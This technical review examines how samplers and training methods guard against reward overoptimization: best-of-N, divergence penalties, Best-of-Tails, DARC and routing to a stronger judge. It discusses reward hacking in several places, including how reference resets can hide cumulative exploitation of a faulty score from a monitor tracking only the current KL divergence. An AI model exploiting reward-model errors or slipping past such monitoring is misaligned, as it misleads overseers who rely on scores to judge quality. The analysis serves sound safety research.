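| Weight of the penalty | Reward model's features | Random network's features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
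| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The reward model's features clearly matter, so a response has to look typical in those features. The best weight on predictability is also high. At 0.8, a response one standard deviation harder to predict than another needs a reward score four standard deviations higher to be chosen.

Predictors that learned their target features more accurately were worse at detecting unfamiliar text. Simplified predictors had errors of 0.24 to 0.28 on these features and gave final accuracies between 81.3% and 82.2%. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model halved that error to 0.127, but accuracy fell to between 78.4% and 80.2%. Yu and colleagues think the stronger predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unfamiliar text. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how limited the predictor is. In the Bayesian head, by contrast,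 uncertainty falls by a known amount with each relevant comparison.

### Does caution detect errors or prefer conventional form?

The prompts asked the language model to put its final answer after four hash signs, and the penalty favoured responses that did so. One problem asks how much someone owes on a $100 loan after three months at 2% a month. The reward model gave a high score to a solution that answered $105 without the hash signs, and a low score to one that correctly answered $106 with them. The penalty reversed the order. It also moved the short solution about rodents in a pet shop from 976th place to 1st out of 1,000, and the wrong solution about laundry from 1st to 996th. In all these cases the correct solution was also the one in the required format, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty detected correctness or format.

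Yu and colleagues write that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters those out. Following the format is part of the task, so this is an improvement, but a one-line program could check for hash signs. They don't report comparing the penalty with such a program or testing it on correct solutions in an unusual form, either of which would show how much else the penalty detects.

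The proof behind the method does not address this question either. It treats each response as a point in a space with familiar and unfamiliar directions. It assumes that the reward model scores the familiar directions perfectly but may be completely wrong about the others, and that true quality depends only on the familiar ones. Under those assumptions, the loss from best-of-N grows with N, while the loss with a suitable penalty stays below a fixed limit. In the earlier example, detail would be a familiar direction and verse an unfamiliar one. The proof therefore assumes that being in verse never makes a response better, so a sampler loses nothing by avoiding it.

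Suppose the features of the correct proof that opens with an odd substitution are two standard deviations harder to predict than average, while an ordinary failed attempt is average in both score and predictability. With a penalty weight of 0.8, the proof has to score more than eight standard deviations above average to rank above the failed attempt. Even a reward model that rated the proof as excellent would be unlikely to score it that high.

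What counts as typical also depends on the predictor's training data, which came from the language model rather than from the reward model's training data. Like the KL and chi-squared penalties, caution can therefore penalise a stronger model's solutions even if the reward model scores them accurately. On BigBench-Hard, responses counted as typical if they resembled this language model's answers to school mathematics problems. It is surprising that caution helped there at all, and nobody has tested whether it would help with prompts that call for a very different kind of answer.

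All these results come from one small language model and from questions with a single correct answer. On such questions, solutions with conventional working are often correct. A typical response is less likely to be a good one when someone asks for a legal term to be explained to teenagers at a safety workshop, because the most typical of 512 drafts is probably a standard definition rather than one written for teenagers.

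## When should a sampler trust an unusually high score?

A top score may be right on one prompt and wrong on the next, so no single N or β suits them all. Best-of-Tails, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, changes the penalty from prompt to prompt according to the pattern of the highest scores. It uses Tsallis divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable setting α:

Tsallis divergence = (average of ratio^α − 1) / (α − 1)

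The ratio is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability, and the average is over the reference model's responses. The result approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals chi-squared divergence when α is 2. The method works as follows:

1. It draws N responses, scores them, and divides each score by the highest possible score, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1.
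2. It takes the K highest scores, with K about √N, and measures how far each one is below 1. The Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values, is the average of log(gap of the next score down, number K + 1 / gap of this score).
3. It sets α = 1 + estimate / (estimate + pivot), where the pivot is the median estimate over a set of prompts.
4. It gives each response the weight (1 + (α − 1) × score / β)^(1 / (α − 1)), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

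With β = 0.01, the sampler is twice as likely to pick a response that scores 1.0 as one that scores 0.5 if α is 2, about four times as likely if α is 1.5, and 429 times as likely if α is 1.1.

The weights in step 4 are the exact solution to the penalised objective only when the penalty is KL. For chi-squared, the exact solution first subtracts a cutoff from every score, as InferenceTimePessimism does. In the earlier example with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and β = 0.1, the exact solution raises the rare response from 0.1% to 0.6%, while the weights in step 4 raise it only to 0.18%. Hsu and colleagues also write the chi-squared method without the cutoff. If their experiments used that formula, they compared Best-of-Tails with a version of the chi-squared method that is more conservative than the objective requires.

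### What the tail estimate measures

Hsu and colleagues assume that the share of responses scoring within g of the maximum is g^(1/κ), where κ is the quantity estimated by the Hill estimator. They call the tail heavy when κ is large.

| κ | Average score | Share of responses scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | one in 10 billion |
| 1 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 79% |

A heavy tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues used the term to mean that a reward model's errors could, in rare cases, be enormous. Hsu and colleagues treat a heavy tail as a warning of overoptimization, but many high scores may just mean that the prompt is easy and the reference model answers it well.

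The estimate also depends on where the scores lie relative to the maximum. The next table uses invented scores for 16 responses, so K is 4. The pivot is 0.1, which Hsu and colleagues used in one of their plots.

| Case | Top five scores | Tail estimate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spread | 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.57 |
| The same scores plus 0.35 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.84 |
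| One outlier | 0.98, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.89 |
| The outlier case with the maximum set twice as high | 0.49, 0.26, 0.255, 0.25, 0.245 | 0.11 | 1.52 |

Adding 0.35 to every score makes the method more cautious, even though it doesn't change any predicted preference. Raw scores also have no natural maximum, so part of what the estimator measures is arbitrary. Using the median as the pivot corrects for a shift that is the same for all prompts, but not for one that differs between prompts.

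In the outlier case, if the other 15 responses all score about 0.5 and β is 0.01, the method returns the outlier about 12% of the time. Like a fixed penalty, the method treats the outlier the same whether it is excellent or worthless.

### Should heavy tails call for more caution?

The method's theory sets an upper limit on how far a sampler falls short of the best possible quality. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as N grows, the choice of weights affects this limit by multiplying the reward model's root-mean-square error by some factor and subtracting the gain in average score. Hsu and colleagues conclude that exponential weights (α near 1) suit light tails and linear weights (α = 2) suit heavy ones.

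This conclusion relies on an approximation that drops terms as large as the ones it keeps. With exponential weights, κ = 10 and β = 0.1, the approximation gives an error multiplier of 3.5, but a direct calculation from the same assumed distribution gives 1.11. At β = 0.01, the multipliers are 251 and 1.25. The table gives the direct results for β = 0.1.

| Tail | Weights | Error multiplied by | Gain in average score |
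|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (κ = 10) | Exponential | 1.11 | 0.081 |
| Heavy (κ = 10) | Linear | 1.02 | 0.039 |
| Light (κ = 0.1) | Exponential | 3.02 | 0.140 |
| Light (κ = 0.1) | Linear | 1.09 | 0.036 |

Without the sampling term, linear weights give the better limit only if the error exceeds about 0.46 for the heavy tail, or about 0.05 for the light tail. Caution therefore helps at smaller errors when high scores are rare, which is the opposite of the method's assumption. The difference comes from coverage, since favouring the best responses barely changes the distribution when most already score near the maximum. When high scores are rare, it means relying on a few responses, and we can learn little about those from the average error.

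Because of this reversal, the case for Best-of-Tails has to come from its experiments. The reversal doesn't show that the method fails, since it concerns an upper limit rather than measured performance, and real scores may not follow the assumed curve.

Those experiments paired three reference models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with four reward models. The tasks were 1,319 GSM8K problems, 512 MATH problems and about 200 multiple-choice questions in college mathematics and chemistry. Hsu and colleagues generated 4,096 responses to each question and tested N up to 1,024. For human preference, they used 805 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm set and treated AlpacaRM's score as true quality.

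Best-of-Tails beat every other method on MATH with Mistral 7B and the Gemma reward model. On the multiple-choice questions, with a Llama language model and a Llama reward model, it matched best-of-N. On GSM8K with Gemma models, it did about as well as the chi-squared method. On AlpacaFarm, quality held up at large N under Best-of-Tails but declined under best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of accuracies, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They also warn that the tail estimate is noisy when N is below about 50. Even if the assumed tail shape is right, the estimate's typical error is about 35% at N = 64 and 18% at N = 1,024.

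### Average quality or win rate

The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal concerns average quality. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a different conclusion by measuring win rate, the chance that a response beats a random one from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win.

They measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two random responses is better. Without constants and logarithms, best-of-N's win rate falls short of a target's by at most

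N × pair error + excess of the target above N

The excess is the part of the target's probability that lies above N times the reference probability. A set of N samples cannot reliably find this part. Sriraman and Block prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no method using only samples and scores can guarantee a better balance between these two terms. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore close to optimal for win rate.

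It still gets worse if N is too large, so they propose a small change. The sampler draws N responses, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. A larger N then makes the cutoff more precise without making the selection more extreme, and the guarantee becomes

excess of the target above M + M × pair error + 1/N

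The next table applies these rules to the earlier example, where the rare response scores 1.0 but may be excellent or worthless. The settings suit this example, but a developer would not know them in advance.

| Method | Average quality, rare response excellent | Average quality, rare response worthless | Win rate, excellent | Win rate, worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 98% | 35% |
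| Best-of-40 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 94% | 91% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 95% | 91% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 0.70 | 0.69 | 95% | 94% |

If the rare response is excellent, going from best-of-40 to best-of-1,000 adds 0.18 to average quality, a quarter of what best-of-40 achieves. It adds only four points to the win rate, because the less usual response already beats the usual one and win rate ignores how much better a response is. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier worst cases depend on rare responses that greatly affect average quality but barely affect win rate.

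So whether a sampler should be cautious depends on what the developer wants. Win rate suits a chatbot whose users mostly compare one adequate answer with another. But it increases little when the sampler finds an answer far better than anything the reference model usually writes, and it counts a slightly dull answer and a dangerous one as one loss each. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pair error guarantees nothing about average quality.

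For win rate, they show that the chi-squared method's shortfall from the target can be many times as large as the modified rule's. The chi-squared method uses the sizes of score gaps, which don't affect win rate. If the less usual response scored 0.51 instead of 0.70, the order and the top tenth would stay the same. But with β = 0.01, the chi-squared method would return the usual response 77% of the time instead of never.

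The paper has no experiments, and its guarantees weaken when responses are compared with those of a strong outside model instead of the reference model, as in many benchmarks. They weaken by a factor of L, the largest ratio of any response's probability under the outside model to its probability under the reference model. For long texts, L could be extremely large.

### Softened best-of-N

Softened best-of-N, the version that HedgeTune can tune, picks among the N responses with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, first convert scores to percentiles between 0 and 1, which removes each prompt's arbitrary constant. They prove that

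KL divergence ≤ log(N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−λ)))

For λ = 2, this limit is 1.94 at N = 100 and never exceeds 2, however many samples the developer draws. A larger λ allows more selection, so at λ = 100 and very large N, a response can become up to about 100 times as common. If one response in 1,000 has a quirk that gives it a top score, the softened version with these settings returns such a response about 10% of the time, whereas best-of-10,000 almost always does.

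The guarantees favour softening only when the reward model makes errors, and the best λ depends on N and on the size of those errors. The guarantees also include a coverage term, equal to 1 divided by the probability that the reference model produces a top-scoring response. If only a few long texts share the top score, this term is so large that the guarantees give no useful bound.

Aminian and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with a 1-billion-parameter language model and N up to 256. With a weak reward model, best-of-N responses became less harmless at large N, and softening reduced the decline. But all the harmlessness scores in that test lay between about 0.48 and 0.52, so the decline was small to begin with. With a strong reward model, ArmoRM, the plotted scores spanned about 0.50 to 0.85. Making the softened choice takes almost no computation,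 but estimating the percentiles took 256 responses per prompt, which is a lot of extra computation for a developer who planned to draw only 16.

### Do high scores survive rewording?

A response might score highly because of one lucky phrase. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by rewriting each candidate several times in the same style and scoring every version. It combines the scores with the cautious formula used for ensembles, so a response is penalized if its score drops under rewording. If one response scores 7, 7, 7 and 3 and another scores 5.8 every time, the first has the higher mean, 6.0, but at β = 1 its cautious score is 4.3, below the second's 5.8.

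The basic version returns the response with the highest cautious score. A second version excludes responses whose mean score is too far above their cautious score. A third, DARC-ε, considers all responses whose cautious scores are within a small distance ε of the highest and returns the one whose scores vary least.

Zou and colleagues had several people rate the selected responses.

| Method | Average rating | Average over the worst 10% of prompts |
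|---|---|---|
| Highest mean score | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| HedgeTune | 7.79 | 7.12 |
| Caution (the penalty for unfamiliar features) | 7.82 | 7.15 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 7.62 |

The basic version's average rating is barely higher than the cautious method's, so much of DARC-ε's lead comes from its tie-breaking rule. DARC-ε's gain over choosing the response with the highest mean score was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least about the original choice, and 1.04 on the fifth where they disagreed most. The reward model's average score fell slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46 in one test, while people's ratings rose. We would expect this if the method were removing overrated responses.

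Rewording answers and scoring 4 to 16 versions of each added 1.5% to 3.2% to the total running time. The spread of scores across versions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement between raters, or 0.41 after controlling for length and average score. Zou and colleagues describe the spread as a screening signal, not a calibrated estimate. It can miss errors that survive rewording. For example, if a reward model overrates apologetic answers and every version still apologises, the scores will be similar but too high. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried rewrites that remove such features. When the spread does reflect differences in taste, DARC has the same weakness as any other penalty on disagreement.

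### Sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

All the rules so far work with the same reward model's scores. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model. Its reward model takes two responses together and predicts which is better, so the arbitrary constant never arises. The reward model's last layer estimates uncertainty much as the Bayesian linear head does, but for the comparison rather than for each score. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before answering, judges the pair instead.

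The reward model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 comparisons from a version of HelpSteer2. The researchers tested the method on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and subtly wrong answers in misleading styles.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Running time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
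| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending the judge 44% of the RM-Bench pairs, chosen for their uncertainty, captured 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 45% for random pairs. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the advantage for a given amount of time is somewhat smaller.

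The judge helped most where reasoning can verify an answer. Sending it 44% of the pairs raised accuracy on RM-Bench mathematics from 59.5% to 83.5%, but on chat only from 67.1% to 73.2%. Sending it every pair raised chat accuracy only to 76.8%. In reinforcement learning, sending the judge 18% of the comparisons raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending about as many comparisons chosen at random gave 28.5%.

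Xu and colleagues did not test best-of-N. A knockout among 64 responses needs 63 comparisons, so at the same 18% rate, the sampler would call the judge about 11 times per prompt. The rate could be higher in practice, because the reward model is more likely to have misjudged the responses that reach the later rounds.

### On a prompt unlike those used for tuning

Each rule has at least one setting that a developer must choose from earlier prompts.

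| Rule | Chosen in advance | Taken from the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | Order of the scores |
| Random pick from the top N/M | M | Order of the scores |
| Softened best-of-N | λ and N | Percentiles of the scores |
| Best-of-Tails | β, K, pivot and maximum score | Gaps between the top scores and the maximum |
| DARC | Strength of caution, any cap or tolerance, and type of rewriting | Spread of scores across rewordings |
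| Routing | Uncertainty threshold and judge | Uncertainty of each comparison |

The first three rules select equally strongly on every prompt. Suppose a developer sets M = 10 because the reference model solves familiar problems about one time in 10. If the model solves an unfamiliar kind of problem one time in 1,000, a random pick from the top tenth of its responses is correct only 1% of the time, even if the reward model ranks every correct solution above all incorrect ones. Raising M to 1,000 would fix that but would also multiply the effect of the reward model's mistakes by 100.

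Best-of-Tails adjusts its caution, but possibly in the wrong direction. In translation tests by LeVine and colleagues, unfamiliar text tended to score lower. Lower scores lie further from the maximum, which reduces the tail estimate and makes the method less cautious.

DARC becomes more cautious on an unfamiliar prompt only if rewording changes the scores more than it does on familiar prompts. Rewording plausibly has a larger effect where a reward model has little relevant training data, but Zou and colleagues selected prompts by disagreement, not by unfamiliarity.

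The most direct evidence on this point comes from routing. The uncertainty estimates were higher on both benchmarks than on the reward model's own dataset, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. An unfamiliar prompt should therefore lead to more calls to the judge, so computing time should rise before quality falls. Whether the extra calls help depends on the judge. They may not help much when the task is to explain a legal term to teenagers, because the best general language model that Zhou and Li tested chose the requested style only about half the time.

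## Can the familiar range be widened instead?

A developer can also keep the sampler's rules and try to make more kinds of text familiar. The reward model then has to be trained to score more kinds of response, and the reference model has to generate them. Changing only one of the models doesn't help much, because a better reward model can't select a proof that the reference model never generates, and more varied output from the reference model gives an unchanged reward model more unfamiliar text to score.

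In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) used a toy problem, generating strings of bits, to compare retraining the language model on good examples with training a reward model to select among the old model's outputs. Retraining works better for long responses, provided the language model can represent the right answer. If it can't, training a reward model can learn faster, depending on how the language model falls short.

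### Comparing the current model's own responses

Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the reward model and the system it trains learn at the same time, with a user giving feedback throughout. Developers usually approximate this in rounds. In each round, the current language model writes pairs of responses, annotators compare them, the reward model learns from the new comparisons, and the language model trains on the updated scores. The next round starts with the resulting language model.

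*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this process at Meta. Annotators delivered over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and the chat model went through five versions. The team collected new comparisons from its latest models because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the responses it scores change.

The familiar range can also move without getting wider. In the early rounds, the team fine-tuned each version only on the best responses from the version before it, and the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data, which helped.

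Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 describes a more recent method that uses a language model as the judge. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep training this judge on the current model's answers to questions that a program can check, and they also use it to compare open-ended responses. The continued training keeps the judge up to date with how the model writes, but practice on checkable answers, such as sums, may not improve its judgment of poems.

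Fresh comparisons mainly reduce response shift. A team that never asks its model to explain legal terms to teenagers won't collect comparisons of such explanations, however many rounds it runs.

### More data and harder data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scaled up the training data in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. People verified part of the data and guided language models in curating the rest. The best model scored highest on seven standard benchmarks at release.

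The gain on unfamiliar data is harder to see. In the disputed cases that Luo and colleagues collected, two of the new models agreed with the judge far less often than an older Skywork model did. The older model has 27 billion parameters, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Training on 26 million comparisons didn't prevent extreme errors, though, and one of the new models chose the requested style only about half the time in RMGAP.

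In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write poor, unfamiliar responses that the reward model scores highly, using disagreement between reward models to find them. They then added these responses to the training data as the rejected responses in new comparisons. Reinforcement learning with the retrained reward models was more stable and gave better results.

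This widens the range only by adding examples of strange responses that are bad. None of the new comparisons teaches the reward model that a strange response can be good, and some might teach it the opposite. If one reward model correctly gives an unusual answer a high score and the others underrate it, the method could label that answer as the worse one in a comparison.

### A few choices from an unfamiliar person

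Sometimes the responses are ordinary but the person judging them is unfamiliar. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) presents a model that predicts a person's next choice from a few of their past ones, without any change to its weights.

They prove that a simplified version of this model cannot adapt fully to some people from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If A scores one point higher than B for a person, that person's average choice is 0.46, and if A scores three points higher, it is 0.91. Tripling the gap in scores only roughly doubles the average choice, and the simplified model applies one fixed linear formula, which can't correct for this mismatch for everyone.

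The paper's claim that adaptation from choices is impossible even for expressive models is stronger than its proof supports. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 95% win rate means a gap of about three points, so a model that can convert win rates back into gaps can learn a person's preferences from enough choices.

Sun and colleagues add the time each choice took, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the model of decision-making they use,

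score gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

The average time is 0.23 units for a gap of 1 and 0.15 units for a gap of 3, and the formula recovers the right gaps. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

| Test | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New people, choices only | New people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, simplified model | 93.6 | 87.8 | 78.3 | 89.1 |
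| Simulated people, GPT-2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 69.4 | 87.5 |
| Food choices, 4 examples, GPT-2 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| Food choices, 16 examples, GPT-2 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

The gains for new people are large in simulation and smaller in the food data, which came from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. No test involved text. People comparing two long answers spend most of their time reading, so response time is probably a poor measure of how strongly they prefer one. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

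### Which comparisons are worth labelling?

Researchers can use the same uncertainty estimate to penalise uncertain responses during sampling and to give those responses priority for labelling. Yu and colleagues made their penalty by reversing a curiosity bonus, so the original bonus would give a rule for choosing which data to collect.

In the earlier example of the Bayesian linear head, the uncertainty was 1 for a response in verse and 0.1 for one with an extra unit of detail. Three comparisons of verse with prose would lower the uncertainty about verse to 0.5, while three more comparisons about detail would lower the uncertainty about detail only from 0.100 to 0.099. Each pair must include both verse and prose, because comparing two equally detailed poems gives the model no information about whether verse is better. A developer should therefore prioritize pairs in which the difference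 between the two scores is most uncertain.

Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by disagreement alone did not beat choosing them at random. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that a good method of choosing needed far fewer comparisons than random choice, though the experiments used a reward model in place of human raters. The best method randomly samples two plausible ways of scoring the responses, based on the uncertainty of the reward model being trained, and compares the top response under each. The labels therefore go to responses that could turn out to be the best, which a sampler is also likely to pick. I expect much of the advantage comes from this, since disagreement alone did so little for Gleave and Irving.

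Uncertain pairs were also a better choice than random ones in the routing experiment by Xu and Lu's group, but that experiment corrected individual choices and did not retrain the reward model.

A common alternative is to choose pairs by score, for example by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that including a higher-scoring response doesn't necessarily make a comparison more informative. Pairs chosen this way tend to have wide score gaps, so the reward model learns little from them unless the annotator disagrees with its ranking.

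Any rule that selects responses for labeling by how much an ensemble's members disagree will miss the errors they all share, so a developer who wants to catch those errors has to label some responses at random.

### Changing what the reference model proposes

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get different proposals. In *Best-of-Better-N* (2026), Lei, Hsu and Chen, who also developed Best-of-Tails, retrieve high-scoring examples related to the request. The reference model rewrites them in the format and style of the task, and the sampler puts them in the prompt before drawing N responses. If this raised the probability of a good response from 0.1% to 2%, 50 samples would be about as likely to contain one as 1,000 were before.

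Lei and colleagues report that, on mathematics and on refusing harmful requests, their method did better at a fixed N and needed fewer samples to reach the same result. Judging by its rewriting step, the method seems to change the content of proposals more than their form, so it may not help much with a good answer in a rare style. It also needs relevant examples, which are scarcest for unfamiliar requests. If the reward model overrated an example, all N candidates may copy that example's flaw.

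*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) steers proposals more directly. Where the language model is very uncertain about the next token, the method uses the reward model's gradient to nudge the text in the direction that would raise the score fastest. The paper reports its clearest gains on tasks the language model fails on its own, and less reward hacking than with other methods, but the gradient is still only as reliable as the score.

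*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares best-of-N selection with changing the prompt, using an exact calculation over five possible outputs. Average true quality starts at 0.31. With one faulty score, best-of-N raises true quality to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10 as N grows, while a limited change in the prompt ends at 0.60. With a different faulty score, a limited change in the prompt lowers true quality to 0.04 even though the score reaches 0.87, so the limit helps only if the score's mistakes lie outside it.

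Training can also favour rare successes. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) trains a language model for use with best-of-N, weighting each response by the factor by which best-of-N would multiply its probability. At N = 64, a response at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 34, and one at the median gets practically none. The paper argues that this justifies models that are "less coherent on average" but better at their best. However, a response that reaches the 99th percentile through a scoring error gets the same high weight as one that deserves its score.

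### Reversing the KL penalty

The usual KL penalty is large when the new model writes things that the reference model rarely writes. Forward KL instead averages log(reference probability / new probability) over the reference model's responses. It penalizes the new model for dropping what the reference model usually writes, but barely penalizes it for adding responses that the reference model rarely writes.

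To find the best distribution, write α for the weight of the penalty. The argument that gave the KL-regularised target then requires score + α × reference probability / new probability to be the same number, λ, for every response. Rearranging gives

new probability = α × reference probability / (λ − score)

A response whose score is close to λ can become enormously more common. The next table uses the earlier example with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with each penalty set so that the average score is about 0.62.

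| Penalty | Usual | Less usual | Rare | Average true quality if the rare response is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 41% | 58% | 1.4% | 0.61 |
| Usual KL | 51% | 41% | 8% | 0.54 |
| Forward KL | 68% | 13% | 19% | 0.43 |

Forward KL keeps more of the usual response and still returns the rare one most often. Developers want this from exploration if the high score is right, but forward KL is the most damaging choice here if the score is wrong.

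Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, trained models on about 8,000 mathematics problems using forward KL and a bonus for variety. With this bonus, even responses with zero reference probability can appear, at a rate that depends only on their reward. A fuller version also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low, to encourage more exploration there. The table gives the percentage of problems from two years of the AIME, a US mathematics competition, that a 7-billion-parameter model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The "hard" problems are those the original model never solved.

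| Training | 2024, hard | 2024, all | 2025, hard | 2025, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.7 | 0 | 64.6 |
| Usual KL | 25.0 | 74.4 | 16.6 | 65.7 |
| Forward KL | 20.0 | 68.8 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Forward KL, flattened reference | 35.0 | 80.9 | 47.9 | 71.4 |

The fuller version solved the most hard problems in both years. But each exam has only 30 problems, so the hard groups are very small. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way also did slightly worse on the whole 2024 exam than it did without the training. Deng and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the newly trained one at intervals, so forward KL may not explain all of the improvement.

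They argue that the usual penalty confines a model to what its reference can already write. In theory it does, but training with that penalty also solved some of the hard problems. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so the boundary depends on how rare a response is. The rewards in these experiments came from checking final answers. With a learned reward model, the least familiar responses would depend most on its scores.

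### Coverage collapse

Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a language model proposes, even when every reward is correct. Audrey Huang, who led the work on the chi-squared penalty, studies this with Jiang and colleagues in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026). They measure coverage as the average over prompts of 1 / (probability of a best response), so a higher number means worse coverage.

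An invented case shows the mechanism. A model gives the best answer (reward 1) 20% of the time and a decent one (reward 0.9) 60% of the time. The other 20% is spread thinly over thousands of worthless answers. A basic reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE adjusts each answer's weight in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.74, so the best answer gets 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 and the decent one gets 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The decent answer gains more because the model writes it more often. After one step of size 1, the average reward rises to 0.75, but the best answer's share falls to 19.7%. Further steps lower that share to about 11% before it begins to recover. The fall would have been deeper if the decent answer's reward had been closer to 1.

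Huang and colleagues prove that this can become extreme. In their worst case, the original model gives a best response at least one time in six, so 36 samples would almost certainly contain one. Yet during training the probability of that response becomes exponentially small, and the number of steps needed to recover becomes exponentially large. Ignoring constants, the exponent is 1/√ε, where ε is how far below the best possible reward the developer will accept. Cutting ε to a quarter doubles the exponent. The proof assumes exact gradients, so noise in training doesn't cause the problem.

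A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the model to come within ε of the best reward, the penalty's weight has to be roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has no noticeable effect until coverage has collapsed.

### What moves when the reference is reset

Huang and colleagues analyse a remedy in which a model is trained for a while with a strong penalty, then becomes the new reference for another round, and so on. Each round stays close to its own starting point, so the model can still produce good responses, but over many rounds it can move far from the original. In their simulation, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the long plateau. They also prove that, for simplified versions of several widely used training methods with resets, the number of samples and steps needed depends on the original model's coverage.

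A reset moves the point from which the KL penalty measures distance, but it doesn't change the reward model, its training data or its scores. If each round reaches its KL-regularised target exactly, k rounds at weight β give the same result as one round at β / k. The next table shows this for the first example, where the three answers scored 1, 2 and 5, using β = 2 in every round.

| Rounds completed | Usual | Less usual | Rare | KL divergence from the current reference | KL divergence from the original |
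|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 51.5% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 0.40 | 3.96 |

By the fourth round, the model gives the rare answer in nearly two responses out of three, but the penalty measures a divergence of only 0.40. If the score of 5 is a mistake, those responses are wrong, and each reset has made the previous round's exploitation of the mistake part of the baseline for the penalty. A developer who monitors only the current KL divergence would therefore see a series of modest steps.

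Huang and colleagues take the reward as given, so their theory doesn't cover this risk. The risk matters less where a program checks the answers. With a learned reward model, the natural precaution is to collect comparisons from the current model before each reset, so that the reward model's data shift with the reference. No theory or experiment has yet shown how many comparisons each reset would need.

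### Does widening only move the boundary?

The familiar range has no sharp edge, so new data can strengthen the guarantee for kinds of prompt that already have a few labels. In the earlier example of the bound by Tang and colleagues, raising coding questions from 1% to 10% of the labelled prompts would cut the prompt factor from about 5 to 1.7, if the training error stayed the same. This partly answers the objection that new data only push the edge outwards and that a search for high scores will find the new edge. A kind of prompt with no labels still has no guarantee.

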